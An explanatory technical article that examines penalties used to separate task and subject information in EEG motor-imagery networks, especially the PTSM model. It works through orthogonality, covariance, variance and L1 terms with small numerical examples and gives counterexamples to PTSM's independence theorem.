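# Separating task and subject information in neural networks with orthogonality, covariance and sparsity penalties, and whether it aids interpretability

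## Why task and subject information mix, and what separating them could mean

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Engineers use it to guess which hand a person is imagining moving, so that someone who cannot move can still steer a cursor or a robotic arm. They train a classifier on recordings from a group of people, but it usually does worse on someone new, and for some people it does no better than chance. Each recording carries information about the task (which hand) and the subject (the person who supplied the data), and a network trained on such recordings learns both.

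One family of remedies splits the network's internal representation into a task part and a subject part. Extra penalties during training push the two parts to be perpendicular, uncorrelated and mostly zero. Jing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PTSM*, built a network of this kind and describe it as interpretable and more accurate on unseen people. Accuracy on unseen people is easy to measure, but interpretability and separation are harder because each term covers several properties, and a network can have one of them without the others.

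### From one person to the next

When a person imagines moving a hand, the mu rhythm (8–12 cycles per second) and the beta rhythm (13–28) weaken over the brain's motor areas, much as they do during a real movement. The pattern varies so much between people that, according to *Subject Separation Network for Reducing Calibration Time of MI-Based BCI*, each new user of a brain-computer interface usually has to sit through a tedious round of recordings before the interface works.

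Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancy between inter- and intra-subject variability in EEG-based motor imagery brain-computer interface*, studied EEG from eight people who each imagined moving the left hand 120 times and the right hand 120 times, recorded with 20 electrodes over the motor areas. For each person they computed two spatial filters, which are weighted sums of the electrodes that make the signal strong for one hand and weak for the other. The log power of the two filtered signals gives two numbers per trial, so each trial can be plotted as a point. With a person's own filters, the centers of the left-hand and right-hand clusters were about 1.2 units apart on average. With someone else's filters, the distance fell to 0.52. The spread within each cluster hardly changed (0.57 against 0.54), so the clusters overlapped more.

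Not all of that fall comes from swapping people. The 1.2 is inflated, because the researchers computed it on the same trials they had used to fit the filters. Signals also vary within one person: two further volunteers, who came back for ten sessions each, showed a drop from 0.81 to 0.29 when filters from one day were applied to recordings from another. Still, when Huang and colleagues tested a classifier on each person after training it on the seven others, it was right 73% of the time on average, with a range from 49% to 90% across people, where guessing gives 50%.

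### How the person gets into the numbers

Some of the differences are anatomical. Saha and Baumert (2020), in *Intra- and Inter-subject Variability in EEG-Based Sensorimotor Brain Computer Interface*, point to the folding and thickness of the cortex, as well as the mental strategy each person brings to the task. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* notes that the skull, which the signal has to cross, has a low conductivity that varies strongly between people. Skull thickness also matters. *Proof-of-concept validation of noninvasive detection of cortical spreading depolarization* discusses a simulation in which thinning a 5.7-millimeter skull by half a millimeter raised the share of voltage reaching the scalp by about half. The simulation dealt with very slow waves, so the figure may not hold for a rhythm of ten cycles per second, but it suggests how a small difference in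 bone could cause a large difference in the data.

Electrode placement adds further variation. Scrivener and Reader (2022), in *Variability of EEG electrode positions and their underlying brain regions*, used brain scans of 20 people to locate the electrodes of a fixed cap. Positions varied with a standard deviation of about 4 to 7 millimeters, depending on the axis. Electrodes C1 and C2 are supposed to mirror each other across the midline, but on average C1 lay over the primary motor cortex and C2 lay closer to the premotor cortex.

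The brain's background rhythms also differ from person to person. Uudeberg, Päeske and colleagues (2025), in *Individual stability of single-channel EEG measures over one year in healthy adults*, recorded nine men once a month for a year. At one electrode, one man's alpha rhythm (8–13 cycles per second) averaged about 80 times the power of another's, while neither man strayed more than 43% from his own yearly average. There were exceptions, such as one participant whose alpha power varied more over the year than the men differed from each other. The frequency at which alpha peaks also differs between people, so a fixed frequency band can bias a measurement against some of them, a concern that *Inter- and Intra-individual Variability in Brain Oscillations During Sports Motor Imagery* repeats from earlier work.

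All these differences affect the same measurements as the task. Suppose that Anna's mu rhythm over the right motor area has a power of 10 at rest and falls to 7 when she imagines moving her left hand, while Ben's falls from 4 to 2.8. Both fall by 30%. But a classifier trained only on Anna's data, with a threshold of 8.5, will label all of Ben's recordings as imagined left-hand movement, even when he is at rest. The power depends on both the task and the person, and its value alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

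Networks can make very good use of the person-specific part of an EEG signal. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, cite an experiment in which a standard network identified the right person out of 40 in 62.6% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, attribute 80.7% of the variance in one set of hand-designed EEG features to the person's identity, though some of that variance may come from the recording conditions, since they did not remove noisy stretches of the recordings.

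### What the mixture costs

The harm to generalization depends on the label. Left or right hand is a paired label, meaning that every person supplies examples of both. Knowing who the person is therefore doesn't help predict the label, and the harm comes from misplaced thresholds, as in Ben's case. A diagnosis is a trait label, meaning that it is fixed for each person. A network can then do well on its training data by recognizing people and memorizing their diagnoses, but this doesn't help it diagnose anyone new.

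Ugail and colleagues trained a classifier only to identify individuals in recordings from 63 people, 33 of them with depression, then looked up the diagnosis of each person it identified. When the same people appeared in the training and test data, this shortcut separated patients from controls perfectly, so the perfect score is not evidence that the recordings contain a sign of depression. They may still contain one, because an ordinary depression classifier did well on people who were not in its training data.

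Mixing task and subject information makes a network harder to explain, and testing on new people only partly solves this. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, describe a dataset on chronic stress where an earlier evaluation had reached an accuracy of 0.90 with the same people in the training and test data. When they tested on people who were not in the training data, they got 0.43 to 0.50, about what guessing gives. They add that even a high score on new people would not show whether the network had found a true brain marker of the condition, a stable physical trait that happens to go with the condition in that group, or a blend of the two. Age, for example, would go with the condition if most of the patients were older than the controls. Anyone who wants to explain a decision, or to learn something about the brain from the network, needs to know which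 of these the network found.

The same problem occurs outside EEG. A speech recording carries the speaker's voice along with the words, and a photograph of a face carries identity along with expression. *Understanding of Task-specific and Subject-specific Components in Surface EMG* (2026) examines how information about hand gesture and person mixes in recordings of muscle activity. Inside a language model, a single feature may respond to several unrelated concepts, and there is no equivalent of subject labels to identify the factors.

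### The mathematics in small numbers

A feature vector is the list of numbers that a network computes for one input at some layer. Each of Huang and colleagues' dots is a feature vector with two entries, but networks commonly use dozens or hundreds.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product of (1, 2) and (2, −1) is 2 − 2 = 0, so the vectors are at right angles. Dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, which means they point in almost the same direction.

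Variance and covariance are computed over a whole batch of trials. The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean, so a feature that never changes has a variance of zero. The covariance of two features is the average product of their departures from their means on each trial. If one feature runs 1, 2, 3 over three trials and another runs 2, 4, 6, the departures are −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2. The products are 2, 0, 2, so the covariance is 4/3, which is positive because the features rise together. A covariance of zero means there is no straight-line trend between two features.

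Independence is a stronger condition than zero covariance. Two quantities are independent when knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Suppose one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a second feature is its square, so it takes the values 1, 0 and 1. Their covariance is zero because the second feature falls as the first goes from −1 to 0, then rises by the same amount as the first goes from 0 to 1. But the two aren't independent, because the first feature completely determines the second.

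The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of its absolute values, so (3, 0, −1) has an L1 norm of 4. Training methods penalize it to get sparse vectors, in which most entries are zero.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen network's features to see what information they contain. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the features and compares it with a threshold. A nonlinear probe can also detect curved patterns. Suppose again that a feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and that −1 and 1 come from Anna's trials and 0 from Ben's. A linear probe can only split these values at one point, so it is right at most two times in three, no better than always answering "Anna". A nonlinear probe can separate values near zero from the rest, so it is right every time.

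### A network with two branches

In the design of Jing and colleagues, the network first gives more weight to the electrodes and moments that matter most. A shared encoder then compresses the recording into 128 numbers. Two small layers, the task branch and the subject branch, convert these same numbers into a task vector and a subject vector, each with 64 entries by default. One classifier predicts the hand from the task vector, and another uses the subject vector to predict which person in the training set the recording came from.

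Both classifiers are trained to be accurate, so the shared encoder has to keep both task and subject information. Before the penalties are added, the task branch can pass along the subject's identity with the hand signal. Identity helps the task classifier little on paired labels, but training doesn't penalize including it. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about one factor can still be read from the part meant for the other. The penalties act on the two vectors at this point in the network. For a new person, only the task branch is useful, because the subject classifier has no label for someone who wasn't in the training data.

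Other designs use separate encoders from the start and add a decoder. Li and colleagues describe a seizure detector with two encoders, one producing a seizure component and the other a patient component. Training requires the two components to add up to the original signal.

### Four meanings of "separated"

In the simplest sense, separating task and subject information means making the task vector and the subject vector perpendicular on each trial. Perpendicular vectors can still contain the same information. For example, if the task vector is (a, 0) and the subject vector is (0, a), where a is a number that varies from trial to trial, the two are always perpendicular, but a can be read from either one.

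Requiring zero covariance would rule that example out, because the two entries rise and fall together across the batch. But it would still allow the squared feature and any pair of vectors that never change, even if both point the same way.

Independence closes those gaps, but the task vector could be independent of either the subject vector or the person's identity. Only independence from identity rules out leakage into the task vector. Even that goal is problematic when the label is a trait such as a diagnosis. Identity determines the diagnosis, so any vector that predicts it must reveal something about who the person might be. Jing and colleagues use the terms orthogonality, decorrelation and independence side by side to describe what their penalties should achieve.

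Separate control concerns what happens when we change one of the vectors. If we replace Anna's subject vector with Ben's and keep the task vector, only the parts of the output that depend on the person should change. If the task classifier receives only the task vector, the hand prediction cannot change, so the swap would not test separate control. The swap is informative when a decoder combines both vectors, because we can check whether the result looks like Ben imagining Anna's movement. An intervention is also informative when it is made earlier, in the shared encoder.

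### Three tests of "interpretable"

One test is whether a person can say what a part of the network encodes. The person looks at the trials on which a feature is strong, proposes a label such as "left-hand imagery", and uses it to predict how the feature will behave on new trials, rejecting the label if the prediction fails.

Probes provide a different test. A researcher trains one probe to read the task from the task vector and another to read the person from it, and hopes that only the task probe succeeds. If the identity probe fails, the vector may still contain identity information that this probe can't detect. For example, the linear probe would have missed the identity information in Anna and Ben's feature.

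The remaining test is to change the feature in the running network and observe the effect. Increasing a feature for left-hand imagery should move the prediction toward the left hand and leave everything else unchanged.

A feature can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Any EEG researcher understands the name "mu power over the right motor area", but a probe could still use that feature to tell Anna from Ben, because their resting levels differ. A task vector of 64 numbers might contain no information about identity and still have no entry that anyone can name. A probe may also identify the person from a part of the task vector that the task classifier ignores, so changing that part does not change the classifier's answer.

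## The penalties and how they are computed

PTSM, the network of Jing and colleagues, combines every penalty discussed here in a single training objective. Each penalty has a formula similar to those of older penalties that can behave very differently in training.

### From the recording to the two vectors

A recording enters PTSM as a grid of numbers, with one row per electrode and one column per moment. Small networks compute two masks from it, a "personalized" one and a "common" one. Each mask gives every electrode and every moment a weight between 0 and 1. PTSM blends the two masks and multiplies the recording by the result, which shrinks the values from electrodes and moments with low weights. The task and subject branches both receive the same masked recording, so the masks alone don't separate task information from subject information.

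The masked recording passes through three convolutional layers, which slide short filters along the time axis, and then through two more layers, which compress the result to the 128 shared numbers. Each branch is a single layer followed by batch normalization and a function called ELU. Batch normalization gives every feature a mean of zero and a variance of one over the batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. ELU leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones so that they never fall below −1.

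Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

total = task loss + λ₁ · subject loss + λ₂ · separation loss + λ₃ · mask loss + λ₄ · contrastive loss

The task and subject losses are small when the two classifiers give high probability to the right answers. The mask loss discourages overlap between the two masks, pushes their weights toward zero and holds the average weight near a target. The contrastive loss makes the features of different trials easier to tell apart. The separation loss is itself a weighted sum of orthogonality, covariance, variance and sparsity terms.

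Jing and colleagues chose the penalty weights by grid search on validation data, but the article doesn't list the values, so it is hard to tell which penalties had the most effect on the trained network.

### Four trials to calculate with

Suppose a batch contains four trials, in which Anna and Ben each imagine moving the left hand once and the right hand once. Each branch has two features instead of 64.

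| Trial | Task vector | Subject vector |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, left | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Anna, right | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Ben, left | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |
| Ben, right | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

The first task feature varies with the hand, but the second varies with the person, so the task branch also encodes identity. In the subject branch, the first feature is zero and the second distinguishes Anna from Ben. Good penalties should shrink the second task feature without changing the first.

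### Orthogonality

PTSM's orthogonality loss is the absolute cosine between the task vector t and the subject vector s, averaged over the N trials in the batch:

orthogonality loss = (1/N) Σ |t · s| / (‖t‖ ‖s‖)

The double bars stand for length. All the vectors in the table have length 1, and every dot product is 0.6, so the loss is 0.6. It would fall to zero if the leaked identity feature disappeared, which is what we want.

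But this depends on how the two subject features happen to be ordered. If we swap them, so that Anna's subject vector is (1, 0) and Ben's is (−1, 0), the subject branch contains the same information, but the loss rises to 0.8, all of it from the hand feature. Training could then reduce the loss by shrinking the useful hand feature and keeping the leak.

The absolute cosine can reach its maximum even in a network with no leakage. Suppose the task vector is (1, 0) for the left hand and (−1, 0) for the right, and the subject vector is (1, 0) for Anna and (−1, 0) for Ben. Knowing the hand doesn't help identify the person, but the absolute cosine between the two vectors is 1 on every trial. Rotating the subject vectors by 90 degrees makes it 0.

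However, the first task feature and the first subject feature share only their position in a list. The two branches have separate weights and separate classifiers, so if we rotate one branch's features and adjust its classifier to match, no prediction changes. In PTSM, the ELU function prevents the branch from producing some rotations, but the branch can always reorder its features. A network could satisfy the penalty by putting its task features in entries 1 to 32 and its subject features in entries 33 to 64, whatever those entries contain.

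A low cosine can also occur by chance. Two random vectors with 64 entries, drawn around zero, have an absolute cosine of about 0.1 on average. The formula also doesn't subtract the vectors' means, so adding a constant to a feature changes the loss even though the feature carries the same information.

Orthogonality is more meaningful when both vectors use the same coordinates, as PTSM's masks do. Corresponding entries in two masks refer to the same electrode and moment, and none of the weights are negative, so the cosine between the masks is small only if they emphasize different parts of the recording.

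Using orthogonality to keep unrelated tasks apart predates these networks. In *Exploiting Unrelated Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, Romera Paredes, Argyriou and colleagues (2012) learned a group of principal tasks together with auxiliary tasks known to be unrelated to them. Both groups used the same input data, and the method pushed them toward orthogonal representations. The researchers hoped that knowing which tasks are unrelated would help keep the model from fitting quirks of the data.

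*Disentangled Latent Spaces Facilitate Data-Driven Auxiliary Learning* (Skenderi, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Several smaller networks each produce a vector the same length as the full compressed code, and the decoder receives the sum of these vectors. An L1 constraint encourages each vector to have only a few nonzero entries, in places where the others are zero. This single term therefore promotes both sparsity and orthogonality. Because the vectors are summed, they all share the same coordinates.

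Another variant compares weights instead of outputs. In *On the Effects of Irrelevant Variables in Treatment Effect Estimation*, Khan, Schaffernicht and Stork (2024) multiply the weight matrices of all the layers in a network, take absolute values and average them, which gives one number for each input variable. They then penalize the dot product between different networks' lists of these numbers. Since the numbers can't be negative, the penalty reaches zero only if no input variable contributes to both networks. This suits a medical table in which some columns are irrelevant, but it would suit EEG less well, because the same electrode picks up signals related to both the task and the person.

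A network can also remove the overlap directly instead of penalizing it. Li and colleagues describe a design that subtracts the feature vector's projection onto an identity vector and predicts only from the orthogonal part that remains. In the table, this would turn Anna's (0.8, 0.6) into (0.8, 0), removing the leak. After the subject features are swapped, it would give (0, 0.6), which removes the information about the hand and keeps the information about the person. An exact projection therefore needs shared coordinates as much as a penalty does.

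Sparse autoencoders for language models meet this condition. They rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and all the dictionary vectors lie in the model's own activation space. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared dot products between all pairs of dictionary vectors to the training loss:

dictionary penalty = λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², summed over all pairs i < j

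This penalty acts on the dictionary, whereas PTSM's cosine acts on the features of individual trials. It usually can't reach zero, because a dictionary has many more vectors than the space has dimensions. For example, the penalty on three vectors of length 1 in a plane is lowest when they lie along three lines 60 degrees apart. Each pair then has a squared dot product of 0.25, for a total of 0.75.

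Other researchers penalize fewer pairs of vectors. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) penalizes two vectors only when they are active on the same input and their similarity exceeds a margin. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead makes the vector that detects one feature orthogonal to the vectors that write the other features back into the activations. This is meant to discourage duplicates, such as several features for "dog".

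### Covariance between the branches

PTSM's covariance loss compares every task feature with every subject feature:

covariance loss = ‖Cov(t, s)‖ / (‖Cov(t)‖ · ‖Cov(s)‖)

Cov(t, s) is a table with one covariance for each pair of features, 64 by 64 in PTSM. Cov(t) and Cov(s) contain the covariances within each branch, with the variances on the diagonal. The double bars now denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

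In the four trials, only the second task feature and the second subject feature covary, with a covariance of 0.6. The task variances are 0.64 and 0.36, so the norm of Cov(t) is about 0.73. The norm of Cov(s) is 1, so the loss is 0.6/0.73, or 0.82. Swapping or rotating the subject features doesn't change the loss, because the formula covers every pair of task and subject features.

The penalty has a clear ancestor in XCov, which Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, introduced for autoencoders. Their network splits its code into class predictions y, such as the expression on a face, and a second set of numbers z for everything else the decoder needs. The penalty is half the sum of the squared covariances:

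XCov = ½ Σ Cov(yⱼ, zₖ)², summed over all pairs

On the four trials, the penalty would be ½ · 0.36 = 0.18. Cheung and colleagues mention an earlier penalty on how the two sets of numbers change when the input changes slightly, whereas their own penalty needs only a batch of outputs. In their face experiments, z came to encode the person's identity.

XCov has a more definite meaning than PTSM's version because one of the two things it compares is the class predictions. If the predictions are certain and correct, zero covariance means that z has the same average for every class. PTSM compares two sets of learned features, neither of which has a fixed meaning. *scCBGM* (2026), which edits measurements of single cells, still uses the older form, applying a squared cross-covariance penalty between known biological concepts and unknown factors.

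Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, had a related problem. They wanted to train an image classifier on synthetic pictures and use it on real ones. A shared encoder captures what the two kinds of picture have in common, and a private encoder for each kind captures the rest. For each kind of picture, their difference loss is

difference loss = ‖HᵀG‖²

where each row of H is the shared vector for one picture and each row of G is the private vector. The formula multiplies every shared feature by every private feature, adds up the products over the batch, and squares the sums. Bousmalis and colleagues call it a soft orthogonality constraint, but it is closer to XCov than to PTSM's cosine. With features that average zero, it is the squared covariance without the division by N. The four trials give (4 · 0.6)² = 5.76, and rotating one branch has no effect.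 *Subject Separation Network for Reducing Calibration Time of MI-Based BCI* carries the design over to imagined movement, treating each person as a separate domain.

*Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) argues that this constraint may be too weak to remove redundant information, and replaces it with a classifier that predicts the domain. The objection is sensible because covariance detects only linear relations. Jing and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that vanishing orthogonality and covariance losses imply independence.

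### Covariance within one branch

Some penalties with similar names never compare the two branches. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, proposed DeCov, which discourages the features in a single layer from duplicating each other:

DeCov = ½ Σ Cov(hⱼ, hₖ)², summed over all j ≠ k

Here h is the list of features in that layer. The task branch in the table leaks the person's identity, but its DeCov penalty is zero because the hand feature and the identity feature don't covary.

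The gradient of DeCov shows how covariance penalties work in general. For feature a on trial m, the gradient is

(1/N) Σ Cov(hₐ, hⱼ) · (hⱼ on trial m − mean of hⱼ), summed over all j ≠ a

The gradient for a feature is large when the feature covaries with another feature that is far from its mean on that trial. XCov has the same gradient, except that the other features come from the other branch. In the table, the gradient for the identity feature on Anna's trials is ¼ · 0.6 · 1 = 0.15. A gradient step of size 1 would reduce the feature from 0.6 to 0.45. The hand feature would stay at 0.8 because it does not covary with any feature in the subject branch.

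The same step would also shrink the subject feature from 1 to 0.91. The penalty is symmetrical, so only the classifiers determine which branch should hold the identity information.

*Region-aware Spatiotemporal Modeling with Collaborative Domain Generalization for Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses another penalty within a layer, which it calls an orthogonal loss. The loss is the squared norm of the difference between the features' covariance matrix and the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). It pushes covariances toward zero and variances toward one. Because of its name, the loss could easily be mistaken for a penalty between task and subject.

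### A ratio that shrinks when features grow

PTSM's covariance loss divides by the size of the features, but unlike a correlation, it still depends on their scale. Doubling every feature in both branches multiplies the cross-covariances by four. It also multiplies each of the two norms in the denominator by four, so the denominator grows by a factor of sixteen and the loss falls to a quarter of its value. In the example, the loss drops from 0.82 to 0.20, although the leak is as easy to read as before.

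The RV coefficient, which Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, trace back to work by Escoufier in the 1970s, avoids this by squaring the numerator:

RV = ‖Cov(t, s)‖² / (‖Cov(t)‖ · ‖Cov(s)‖)

The doubling now multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by sixteen, so RV for the four trials stays at 0.36/0.73, or 0.49. RV lies between 0 and 1, and shifting, rotating or rescaling a whole branch doesn't change it. With one feature per branch, RV is the squared correlation between the two features.

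A network trained with PTSM's ratio can lower its loss by making features larger. It can do this easily through the learned scale in batch normalization, and the classifiers can compensate with smaller weights. Whether this happened in PTSM depends on the other terms, especially L1, which favors smaller features. But a falling covariance loss during training wouldn't prove that the branches were sharing less information.

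### Small batches

Covariances estimated from a small batch are noisy, and squaring them makes the errors positive, so they add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the task and subject branches each have 64 features, all independent of one another, and the batch has 64 trials. For independent features, the expected squared correlation in a sample of n trials is 1/(n − 1), here 1/63. With 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of task and subject features, the expected squared norm of the cross-correlation matrix is about 4,096/63, or 65, even though the true value is zero. With 6,400 trials it would be about 0.64.

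The RV coefficient has the same problem. Josse and Holmes give a formula for its expected value when two sets of variables are unrelated, and that value is about 0.5 for the same 64 features and 64 trials. They also describe a simulation in which RV rose only from 0.85 to 0.99 as two initially uncorrelated sets of variables became steadily more correlated.

The effect on PTSM's ratio is worse. If all features have a variance of one, the same batch gives a loss of roughly 0.06 when the branches are independent and about 0.09 when the subject branch is an exact copy of the task branch. The loss therefore barely distinguishes complete separation from complete duplication at this batch size. With unlimited trials, the two values would be 0 and 0.125.

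The noise also biases training. The squared sample covariance between two independent features is, on average, proportional to the product of their variances divided by the number of trials. Training with a penalty like XCov can reduce this value by shrinking the features, even when no leakage remains.

Cheung and colleagues report no trouble with batches as small as 50, and it may be that the other losses usually outweigh the bias. They mention a moving average over several batches as an option. For measuring separation after training, there are better tools. Josse and Holmes describe an adjusted RV that replaces each squared correlation r² with

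1 − (n − 1)/(n − 2) · (1 − r²)

This averages zero for unrelated features. Another option is a permutation test, which shuffles the trials of one branch many times, recomputes the coefficient each time, and checks whether the original value stands out from the shuffled ones. For EEG, the shuffling needs some care because trials from the same person resemble each other.

### Constant features and the variance term

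The easiest way to get zero covariance is to stop varying. If the task vector is always (1, 0) and the subject vector is always (0, 1), the orthogonality loss and XCov are both zero and the vectors contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. Cogswell and colleagues acknowledge that setting all the weights to zero minimizes DeCov. (PTSM's own ratio becomes 0/0 for constant features, so it is undefined there.)

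Other losses usually prevent complete collapse. In the networks of Cheung and Bousmalis, a decoder has to reconstruct the input from the features, which it can't do if they are constant. PTSM has no decoder, but its classifiers need features that vary. Individual features can still collapse as long as enough others remain. PTSM therefore adds a variance term:

variance term = −(sum of all task variances + sum of all subject variances)

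This is minus the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the two covariance matrices. For the four trials, it is −(0.64 + 0.36 + 0 + 1) = −2.

Jing and colleagues call this term "mutual information maximization", and their ablation study calls it mutual information minimization, but it is neither. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, while the trace only measures how widely the features spread. Multiplying every feature by ten leaves its mutual information with the hand unchanged but makes the trace a hundred times larger. Adding random noise to the features would raise the trace but lower the mutual information.

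Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, designed a more careful variance term. VICReg trains image networks without labels by making the features of two altered versions of the same picture agree. Constant features agree perfectly, so collapse is a serious danger. Along with a covariance penalty inside each set of features, VICReg charges each feature for having too small a standard deviation:

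variance hinge = average over features of max(0, γ − √(variance + ε))

The target γ is usually 1, and ε is a tiny constant. Once a feature reaches the target, the term no longer encourages growth, whereas PTSM's trace rewards growth without limit.

The square root also matters because the gradient of a variance is proportional to a feature's distance from its mean, so it weakens as the feature's spread shrinks, just when it is most needed. The gradient of a standard deviation keeps its strength until the spread is very small. Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, trained an image network with each kind of hinge at weights from 0.001 to 100. At the default weight of 1, both versions reached about 89.5% accuracy on a set of photographs in ten classes. At lower weights, the variance version survived at 0.4 but collapsed at 0.35, while the standard-deviation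 version survived at 0.01 and collapsed at 0.003. Collapsed networks scored 16% to 23%, where guessing gives 10%.

PTSM's trace term is a variance, so its push on the features also weakens as they shrink. In VICReg, the opposing force that pulls features together weakens too, so the balance between the two forces hardly changes for the variance version. In PTSM, the opposing force is an L1 penalty, which is harder to overcome because it pulls just as hard on a small feature as on a large one. Dizayee's exact thresholds won't carry over to an EEG network with labels and different losses, but the weakening of the push follows from the formula.

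### Sparsity

PTSM's sparsity loss adds up the L1 norms of the task and subject vectors over all trials:

sparsity loss = Σ (‖t‖₁ + ‖s‖₁)

On each trial in the table, the task vector contributes 1.4 and the subject vector contributes 1. The total over four trials is 9.6.

The sparsity formula does not divide by N, although the other three terms are averages or covariances. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 64 therefore doubles the sparsity loss and leaves the others at about the same size. A sparsity weight that works for one batch size may be far too strong for another.

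The L1 penalty makes features sparse because its gradient doesn't weaken near zero, so it can push small values all the way to zero. It also shrinks the values that stay nonzero. If a feature should be 3 and the loss is the squared error plus the feature's absolute value, the loss is lowest at 2.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this bias in sparse autoencoders and the designs that followed. Gated autoencoders compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and apply the penalty only to the first computation.

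Top-k sparsity drops the penalty. The network keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 1 the values (3, 0.5, 0.2) become (3, 0, 0). *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) traces the method to Makhzani and Frey in 2013. Researchers can set the number of active features directly, and the values the network keeps don't shrink. But every input gets the same number of features, however simple or complicated it is. BatchTopK instead sets a total number of features for the batch and divides it among the inputs. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders* proposes choosing k for each input by matching the size of the features to the size of the input.

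Some designs combine top-k with an L1 penalty. For example, the hierarchical autoencoder that penalizes duplicate "dog" features uses top-k, then applies a small L1 penalty to features outside the top k.

### One step of training

The four penalties act at the same time. The table below gives their values for the four trials and the push each one exerts on Anna's task vector (0.8, 0.6) in her left-hand trial. A push is the negative gradient, so a positive number increases the feature. All the weights are 1, and the pushes exclude the classifiers' gradients.

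| Term | Value | Push on hand feature | Push on identity feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | 0.60 | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Covariance ratio | 0.82 | +0.39 | −0.18 |
| Variance | −2.00 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| L1 | 9.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sum | 9.02 | −0.09 | −1.04 |

A step of size 0.1 changes the vector to about (0.79, 0.50). The identity feature shrinks by 17% and the hand feature by about 1%, which looks like a success.

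The individual rows are less reassuring. The covariance ratio pushes the hand feature up about twice as hard as it pushes the identity feature down, because larger features lower the ratio. The variance term rewards anything that varies, including the leak. Without L1, the identity feature would hardly move, since the variance term's +0.30 nearly cancels the −0.34 from the two penalties meant to remove that feature. L1 penalizes both features. The step works because the other terms happen to offset L1's effect on the hand feature, and different weights could easily give a different result.

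L1 and the variance term together also don't keep a feature at a reasonable size. Suppose a task feature alternates between +a and −a over the four trials. L1 pulls it toward zero with a force of 1, and the variance term pushes it outward with a force of a/2, so they balance when a is 2. If a is below 2, L1 is stronger and the feature shrinks to zero, but if a is above 2, the variance term is stronger and the feature grows without limit. Other parts of the training have to prevent both outcomes, such as the classification losses, PTSM's mild penalty on large weights (weight decay), and early stopping.

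The two terms are compatible, however, for features that are rarely active but strong when they are. Suppose a feature equals 1 on half the trials and 0 on the rest. Its average absolute value is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. If it instead equals 5 on a tenth of the trials and 0 otherwise, its average absolute value is still 0.5, but its variance is 2.25. The L1 penalty is the same, while the variance reward is nine times as large. A feature that responds only to Anna would fit this pattern well in the subject branch, but it would fit just as well in the task branch, where it would leak subject information.

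## What zero penalties prove and do not prove

Jing and colleagues state a theorem that if PTSM's orthogonality and covariance losses approach zero, the task and subject vectors are perpendicular and statistically independent. They add that the task vector then predicts the hand as well as the whole recording does. Instead of giving a proof, they cite a paper by Dunion and colleagues on conditional mutual information in reinforcement learning. Conditional mutual information is sensitive to every kind of dependence, but the two losses measure only angles and linear trends.

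The theorem is false, and small examples are enough to show it.

### Two counterexamples

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each supply the same number of trials, and the network codes them as s = −1, 0 and 1, respectively. The subject vector is (s, 1, 0) and the task vector is (0, 0, 1 + s²).

| Person | Subject vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Ben | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
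| Carla | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

Every dot product is zero. Only the first subject entry and the last task entry vary, and their covariance is zero, as in the earlier example of a feature and its square. Both losses are therefore zero, but a task vector that ends in 1 always comes from Ben.

Nothing changes if the network also does its job. Add a fourth entry to both vectors, which is always 0 in the subject vector and is 1 or −1 in the task vector, depending on the hand. If everyone imagines each hand equally often, the dot products and covariances stay at zero. The classifiers can now get every hand and every person right, and the task vector still gives Ben away. (ELU keeps values above −1, so PTSM would need smaller codes, such as −0.5, 0 and 0.5, but the argument is the same.)

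The other counterexample is the earlier pair of perpendicular vectors with the same content, (s, 0) and (0, s). A covariance penalty should be large here, but PTSM's is a ratio that shrinks as the features grow. Let s be 1 for Anna and 21 for Ben, with equally many trials from each. The variance of s is 100, so the ratio is 100/(100 · 100), or 0.01. Moving the two values of s further apart brings the ratio as close to zero as we like. The theorem concerns losses that approach zero, so this example meets its conditions even though the two branches have exactly the same content.

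If the features followed a joint normal distribution, covariances of exactly zero would imply independence. Even then, a theorem about losses that only approach zero would fail, because s in the last example could be normal with a very large variance. Normality is also an unrealistic assumption, because training the two classifiers favors features that form clusters, one for each hand or each person, and clustered features are not normal.

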